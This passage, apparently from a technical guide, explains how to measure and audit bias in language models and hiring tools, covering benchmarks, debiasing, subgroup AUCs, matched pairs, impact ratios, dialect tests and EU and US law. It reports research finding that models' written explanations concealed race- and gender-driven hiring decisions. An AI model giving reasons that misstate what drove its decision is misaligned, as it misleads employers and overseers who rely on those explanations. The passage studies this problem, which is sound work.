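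The tasks differ in how directly they use the associations that an internal test measures. WEAT and the pronoun task both concern links between gender and careers, whereas a hate-speech detector also depends on insults, tone and the labels it learned from.

The correlation between internal bias measures and unfair decisions also depends on the test data. Orgad and colleagues took their internal measure from the same data as the task. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the test with an internal measure from a different dataset and found almost no correlation (r² = 0.025). Elsafoury and Katsigiannis found a consistent positive correlation between CrowS-Pairs scores and unfairness in toxicity detection only after balancing the groups in the test set.

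Noise can hide a real relationship as well. If a test's reliability is the correlation between its results on two equivalent sets of questions, then

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Two tests with reliabilities of 0.39 and 0.11 would correlate at only about 0.21 even if they measured exactly the same thing.

Fine-tuning data can outweigh an earlier change to the model. Developers often adapt current language models by prompting instead, which leaves the parameters unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure before and after adaptation and found that bias can carry over from the pretrained model to the task. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cites evidence that internal bias is more strongly linked to task-level bias with prompting and in summarisation than in several fine-tuning studies.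 Pretraining data may therefore matter more for prompted systems than the older experiments suggest.

### Benchmarks and current language models

Like internal scores, multiple-choice benchmark scores may fail to predict a system's behaviour, since most users ask for longer text. In *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025) adapted the multiple-choice test BBQ by turning its situations into story openings, in English and Korean. They had ten language models continue the stories and measured how often the results were neutral or biased. The findings were inconsistent with those from the multiple-choice version.

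In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. On two well-known tests, BBQ and BiasAsker, most models nearly always gave the neutral answer. The other eight tests detected bias. When the models wrote free-form descriptions of people, they tended to follow stereotypes, but when they had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they mostly favoured women. A model's neutral answers to direct questions are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in either situation.

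The eight tests also ranked the models differently from most to least biased. Guey and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 when there is no agreement and 1 when the rankings are identical. W was 0.07, no higher than expected by chance. The models might have been too similar to rank, so the researchers added six weaker ones. Some tests became more reliable, but the rankings still didn't agree.

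The study concludes that the tests probably measure different things. Noise remains a possible explanation, because each test had only 12 to 40 questions and several were still unreliable. Two had reliabilities of 0.22 and 0.13 even with the weaker models included, so they would correlate at only about 0.17 even if they measured the same thing. The study could rule out only strong agreement between the tests.

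Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, directly compared models' associations with their decisions, using Chilean surnames. Eight models divided 100 probability points among outcomes such as attending a more or less prestigious university. They gave high-status outcomes 6 to 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. The models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid who differed only in name.

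In five models, an elite surname changed these scores by reliably less than 0.1 standard deviations, which the study had defined in advance as negligible. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association but almost no effect on decisions. Llama 4 Maverick, the only model with a statistically detectable advantage for elite names, had one of the weakest associations.

Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study can't establish that the two are unrelated. The decisions also varied so little between models that a correlation would have been hard to detect. The results for individual models are better evidence, since they show that a strong association need not affect a decision when the relevant facts are available.

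### What debiasing costs in general ability

Debiasing may make a model worse at other tasks, and a loss of ability can improve its bias score. On CrowS-Pairs, for example, a model that guesses at random would score about 50%, which is the ideal result. Researchers should therefore measure a model's ability alongside its bias.

In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to make similar predictions for sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Llama-2's gender bias score fell from 60.3 to 54.1 on CrowS-Pairs and from 70.6 to 55.5 on StereoSet. A score of 50 counts as unbiased on both tests. The researchers report that the models maintained their performance on two tests of language understanding.

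In one comparison, INLP, an older erasure method, improved BERT's gender score on CrowS-Pairs from 58.0 to 51.2 but worsened its score on StereoSet from 60.3 to 67.3. Two developers who each used only one of these tests would reach opposite conclusions about whether INLP had reduced bias.

Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 10,000 questions from an open-ended version of BBQ. Half of the questions gave too little information to answer, and for these the bias score was

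(stereotyped answers − anti-stereotyped answers) / all answers

In the main model, LLaDA, this score fell from 0.465 to 0.118 for age and from 0.361 to 0.012 for socioeconomic status. Saito and colleagues report that debiasing did not worsen performance on tests of mathematics, instruction following and general knowledge.

The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so the model may have learned to answer "neither" to that type of question without becoming fairer elsewhere. Bias scores also varied by more than 40% across 24 settings for generating text, such as how many words the model filled in at once, and debiasing did not eliminate this variation. Switching to a faster setting could therefore change a system's measured bias even if its training data and parameters stayed the same.

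### What a clean dataset score allows

If a dataset's bias score falls after cleaning, the text contains less of the pattern that the test measures. This helps a developer choose between two versions of a corpus or document what it contains. If the pattern is harmful in itself, as when a corpus demeans a group, reducing it may be worthwhile whether or not later decisions become fairer.

A bias score doesn't show that the trained system will treat groups equally, or that it will be fairer than one with a worse score. To find out, the developer has to measure error rates for each group on the actual task, using the final model, prompt and generation settings. The test has to use long answers if the system writes them. It should also include identity terms that cleaning removed from the fine-tuning data, because the model may have learned about them in pretraining.

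Overall accuracy and both error rates belong in the same test, and anyone who retrains even the last layer has to repeat it.

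## Testing a system before release and in use

A release test runs the finished system on cases with known answers and compares the results for different groups. The developer first finalizes the model, prompt, settings and cut-off, since changing any of them can change the gaps between groups. The developer then chooses the groups and the errors that matter, sets the largest acceptable gap, collects enough cases from each group and runs the test. Setting the limit after the test may tempt the developer to choose one the system already meets. After release, the developer can repeat the comparison on real decisions, which may involve different people and texts from those in the test.

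### Ranking errors within and between groups

The equal-opportunity gap and the false-positive gap both depend on the cut-off. A developer who hasn't chosen one yet can use the AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures how well a system ranks cases:

AUC = P(a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one)

An AUC of 1 means that every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, while random scores would give 0.5. A single AUC for the whole test set can hide poor results for a small group. In 2019, Borkan and colleagues proposed calculating three more AUCs for each group, each from a different selection of comments.

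| Measure | Toxic comments used | Harmless comments used | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | The system confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC | Don't mention it | Mention the group | False alarms on harmless comments about the group |
| BNSP AUC | Mention the group | Don't mention it | Missed abuse of the group |

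BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative" and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive". "Positive" means toxic, and the background is all the comments that don't mention the group.

Suppose a classifier gives eight comments these scores:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Mention gay people | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| Don't mention them | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.65 |

The subgroup AUC is a perfect 1, because both toxic comments about gay people score higher than both harmless ones. The BNSP AUC is also 1. The BPSN AUC is only 0.25, because one of the four pairs is in the right order (0.65 against 0.60). A cut-off low enough to catch every toxic comment would also flag both harmless comments about gay people, while a cut-off above 0.70 would flag neither but miss both toxic comments in the background.

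Good values on all three measures don't guarantee that the final decisions are fair, because a developer can still choose a bad cut-off. The test therefore also needs to measure each group's error rates at the cut-off the system will use.

### Changing one detail at a time

Results for each group show whether outcomes differ but not why. To find out whether the attribute itself affects a decision, a developer can use matched pairs, running the same text twice with only the name or pronouns changed. Let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which the system accepts only the first version, and c the number in which it accepts only the second. Then

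gap = (b − c) / n

McNemar statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If neither version has an advantage, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in only about 5% of tests. Suppose a system reads 400 resumes under a woman's name and again under a man's. It accepts 40 resumes only under the woman's name and 20 only under the man's. The acceptance rates differ by five percentage points and the statistic is 6.7. A value at least that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. A comparison of 400 women with 400 different men could easily produce a five-point gap by chance, because the candidates would also differ in other ways.

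A language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so some decisions about a resume will change when the name is changed, even if the name has no effect. These random changes should favor each name about equally often. A single resume that a model accepts under one name and rejects under another is therefore weak evidence of bias.

Matched pairs are easy to build because they don't require a correct answer for each case. But they test only the cue that the developer changes. Swapping the name on a resume can't reveal bias that comes from the rest of its wording, which the PNAS resume study found also affected scores.

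### How many cases a test needs

For two separate groups with similar rates near p, a rough formula for the number of cases needed in each is

n = 2p(1 − p) · (2.8 / d)²

where d is the gap to detect. A test of this size has an 80% chance of finding the gap at the 5% significance level. If a system recognises about 80% of true cases, finding a five-point gap takes about 1,000 true cases from each group. If a tenth of the comments about each group are toxic, that means collecting about 10,000 comments per group. A ten-point gap needs only a quarter as many.

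A perfect result on a small sample can also be misleading. If a system wrongly flags none of 30 harmless comments in a dialect, its real false-positive rate could still be nearly 10%.

Sample sizes shrink quickly when a developer looks at intersections of groups, such as older Asian women. Two genders, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. If 10,000 people were spread evenly across them, each combination would have 250 people, enough to estimate a rate near 50% to within about six percentage points. Real groups are far less even, so some combinations would have fewer people and less precise estimates.

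Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, show why the combinations still matter. They gave nine language models about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, after removing names and other personal details from the resumes. Their fairness measure was the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

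Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. GPT-4o's lowest ratio was 0.997 for gender but 0.774 for race, so a test of gender alone would have found almost no disparity. When the researchers combined race and gender, the lowest ratio for each of the nine models was below 0.8, ranging from 0.603 to 0.773.

These figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-4o's race ratio runs from about 0.70 to 0.85, so the test doesn't show whether the model meets the standard. The lowest ratio among many small groups also tends to be low by chance. Missing answers make the figures harder to interpret. GPT-4o selected 64.4% of Native American women and 61.2% of Native American men but only 59.3% of Native Americans overall, presumably because some candidates stated their race but not their gender.

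The researchers work for the hiring company Eightfold, whose own product had a lowest combined ratio of 0.906. That product was trained on hiring data, while the language models were not trained for the task. The impact ratio also does not measure whether the selected candidates were suitable. The dataset records who reached an interview or an offer, so the researchers could have compared true positive rates too, though past hiring decisions may be biased.

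### Hiring tests with a realistic prompt

A system can pass a simple test and fail a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models read real resumes from information technology workers and decide whom to interview. They used matched pairs of resumes, changing names and pronouns to suggest a candidate's race and gender. Each prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring. Most results are averages over the four instructions.

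With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work, as the gaps between groups were close to zero, and about two points or less for the four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11.

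Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under this instruction, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. The gaps reached 12 points across the main tests and 15 with some individual instructions.

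Whenever realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description were responsible, but deleting them left the gaps about the same size. A description from Palantir, a data analysis company, had a similar effect. Every realistic prompt also contained an instruction against bias, so these tests don't show whether the instructions contributed to the gaps.

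Part of the increase may have come from how demanding the prompts were. The four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates with the simple prompt, but between 40% and 83% with the realistic one. If scores follow a bell curve, lowering one group's scores by 0.2 standard deviations reduces its acceptance rate by only 2.4 points if the rate was 95%, but by 7.9 points if it was 50%. The same preference could therefore look about three times as large in a test that accepts fewer candidates. A developer should set the acceptance rate in a test close to the rate expected in use.

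The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the gaps may not apply to current models. Tests of newer models disagree about the direction of bias. The models that Guey and colleagues tested also mostly favoured women, while the models in the PNAS study scored women lower in the most male-dominated occupations. The realistic prompts in Karvonen and Marks' study still left out detailed job descriptions, which a real employer would normally include.

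### College names and written reasons

Karvonen and Marks also tested colleges as a proxy for race. They added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymised resumes, using Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, to suggest a Black candidate and Georgetown and Emory to suggest a white one. They chose colleges of similar standing in the same two cities to reduce the effect of prestige and location.

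The models favoured candidates with links to the historically Black colleges. A college's name can suggest things besides race, so no choice of colleges can fully show that the models were responding to race. The preference shrank when the researchers edited the models' internal representations of race, using directions they had found in entirely different texts, which is better evidence that race played a part.

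The models' written explanations didn't reveal the bias. The researchers searched them for relevant words and had GPT-4o review them, but found none that gave race or gender as a reason for a decision. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had received special training in reasoning, chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often in this test. The researchers also examined 63 resumes on which it had changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either attribute.

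In one example, the model evaluated the same resume under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both explanations listed the candidate's long technical experience as a strength and a career spent in the military and government as a concern. The strengths outweighed the concern in the explanation for Williams but not in the one for Baker. Either explanation would look reasonable to a manager who saw only that one, so a developer has to compare decisions across many such pairs of resumes.

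### Editing race and gender directions

Karvonen and Marks also changed the open models' internal representations directly, with an edit related to concept erasure. They found the directions for race and gender in short decision scenarios that a language model had written, then applied them to the real resumes. For each attribute, the edit has four steps:

1. At each layer, average the model's vectors over texts about one group and over texts about the other. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
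2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation σ, and scale the whole vector to length 1. This gives a direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. While the model reads a resume, move every vector v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

If the two groups average 1 and 3 along u, the midpoint is 2. Vectors at 2.7 and 0.8 both move to 2, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell candidates apart. The researchers apply the edit for race and gender together, at every word and in every layer.

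In this example, deleting the direction would set every vector's value along it to 0, which is outside the usual range of both groups. Deletion worked for two of the open models but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers. Moving vectors to the midpoint avoided this damage.

The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than one point and always to less than 2.5 points, including in the college test. The vectors may still contain information about race or gender. Because the second step divides by σ, the groups' average vectors can still differ, so a probe might tell the groups apart. The researchers aimed to change decisions rather than hide the attribute from every possible classifier.

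After the edit, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 model and 3.7 for the smaller one. The edit also changed how often some models accepted candidates. With the realistic prompt, the smaller Gemma-3 model accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67.0% after it, while Mistral Small's rate fell from 39.7% to 32.9%.

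The researchers attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain all of the increase for Gemma-3. If two equally large groups have acceptance rates 12 points apart, raising the lower rate to match the higher one would raise the average by only six points, less than half of the increase. An employer who applied the edit would have to recheck the overall acceptance rate and the quality of the selected candidates.

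The method also requires access to the model's internal vectors, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have. These customers can test many realistic prompts, but a result for one company's description may not hold for another's.

### Totals that hide bias

A vendor may screen applicants for hundreds of jobs, and a total over all of them can hide bias in each one. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs:

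| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but rarely for finance jobs. The recommendation rates for each job fall below the four-fifths standard, but they look equal when the two jobs are combined.

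Overall acceptance rates can also make a system look biased when it isn't biased for any job. If it accepts 60% of each group's applicants for one job and 20% for another, a group that mostly applies for the second job will have a lower overall rate than a group that mostly applies for the first. Comparing the groups' rates for each job separately avoids both mistakes.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found the first problem in real decisions. They obtained records from the vendor pymetrics covering about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The system contains no language model. Applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each job, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish the game results of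 at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The classifier then either recommends or does not recommend each applicant.

Overall, the classifiers recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. The researchers then examined each position separately and counted it as having an adverse impact if its ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for the number of positions.

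| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Further applications recommended at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 11,513 further recommendations would have been spread across 39,986 applications from Black candidates to these positions, which implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points. Chance may have widened some of the gaps, because the comparison uses whichever group had the highest rate at each position.

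Dividing the jobs into broad occupations still didn't reveal most of the problem. Only architecture and engineering had overall ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

The study probably misses some cases. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and the researchers left out positions where too few people had stated theirs. Differences are also less likely to be statistically significant when a group is small. If 58% of a very large group are accepted for a job, the rate for a group of 30 must fall to about 41%, a ratio of 0.70, before the difference is significant, even without the correction. A ratio of 0.75 would therefore not be counted.

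### What the vendor did before release

According to Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics aims to debias every model before using it. In a study the company funded, outside researchers had inspected seven models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The later disparities show that such a check doesn't guarantee equal results in use. One possible reason is that applicants for a particular job differ from the people in the data the vendor used for its check. The games include no questions about race, but some results may act as proxies for it.

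The evidence doesn't show that the classifiers broke the law or that they were worse than the hiring methods they replaced. The researchers had no independent measure of how suitable the applicants were, and they couldn't tell whether a fairer test would have served the employers equally well. According to Stanford HAI's summary, the tools increase racial bias, but showing this would require a comparison with similar hiring without them. The 26% it reports as the share of Black applicants who applied to an affected position is the share of applications in the paper, where the share of applicants is 30.7%.

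Checking each job separately still misses a problem that appears only across employers. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, fewer than one person in 5,000 would have been rejected for all ten. The vendor stores a person's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days, so one poor session can affect many applications.

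Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment were close to independent. The comparison exaggerates the vendor's effect, because the earlier researchers designed the applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and some would do poorly with many employers even if each used a different test.

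### Testing with the dialects people use

A dialect can reveal a person's background even when a text contains no name. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University tested how ten open-weight language models judge people who write in different varieties of English (Dalhousie News, *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, 2026). They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each group expressing one meaning in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They then measured how strongly the models linked each writer, as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, to words such as "reliable" and "shady".

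This method adapts a 1960s experiment in which people rated recordings of one speaker using different accents. Earlier tests of language models mostly compared Standard American English with African American English, which differ in both social prestige and the race they suggest. The two Nigerian varieties help separate the effects of race and prestige because they suggest the same nationality but differ in prestige.

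The study found that models can associate the dialects with different stereotypes. Abdullah explains in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that the bias lies in the probabilities a model gives to words, so ordinary tests of its answers won't detect it. The method is therefore useful for finding hidden associations, but it doesn't show how often a housing company's system would reject someone, because the test of Chilean surnames found that a strong association doesn't necessarily affect decisions.

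The more than half a million scores all come from the same 260 groups of sentences, so adding more models doesn't show whether the result holds for other sentences. The conclusion that dialect caused the differences also depends on the four versions being equally natural, and automatic translations into African American English have had trouble sounding natural.

Tests with German dialects have found bias in models' decisions as well as in their associations. *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (AIhub, 2025) describes a test of ten models, including GPT-5, with texts in Standard German and seven regional dialects. According to *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), every model linked dialect speakers with negative adjectives and showed the same bias in its decisions. Telling a model that someone spoke a dialect increased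 the bias more than giving it text written in the dialect did. A developer could delete such a statement, but the person's own writing would still reveal the dialect.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reports an audit of Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, which was already in use. Rufus gave worse answers to questions in less privileged dialects of English, and typing errors widened the difference. Some customers therefore receive worse service, which is a harm even if no one is rejected. The result also suggests testing dialect and typing errors together, since a test with carefully edited sentences could understate the problem.

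Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Even when a text began in African American English, the models were more likely to continue it in Standard American English. Whether this is a fault depends on the task. Some speakers of the dialect prefer a chatbot that answers in standard English, but a program that completes a person's own message shouldn't change how that person writes.

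Moderation systems need similar tests. *DIA-HARM* (2026) compares detectors of harmful content across 50 English dialects and points out that people who spread disinformation may use dialects too. A test should therefore include both harmful and harmless texts in each dialect, because a test with only harmless texts can measure false alarms but not missed abuse.

Systems that process speech need to be tested on recordings. *Accent bias* (Schlosser 2026) reports on a University of Washington study in which Google and OpenAI models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than British and American speakers reading the same script. A test of the written transcripts would have missed this difference. Orji advises organisations to test a model on the dialects its users speak before release rather than after someone complains.

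### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this work compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include most tools for selecting job applicants. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. If developing a system involves no training, these duties apply only to the test data.

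The Act doesn't set a maximum gap between groups or say which measure to use. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for the specific groups on which it will be used. Article 72 requires providers to monitor the system after release.

European data protection law generally prohibits processing personal data such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the AI Act makes an exception when providers of high-risk systems strictly need such data to detect and correct bias. They have to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Gender and age aren't in this category,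 so the ordinary rules on personal data apply.

The Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties in areas such as hiring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and extending the exception for sensitive data to systems that aren't high-risk. Providers should check the amended text for the current date and conditions.

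The four-fifths rule comes from US guidance on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A low ratio can prompt an investigation but doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order put this approach to discrimination under review, with uncertain consequences. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the city's guidance appears to let auditors combine a vendor's data from different jobs and employers. Under that reading, pymetrics could have met the four-fifths standard for race despite the disparities in individual jobs.
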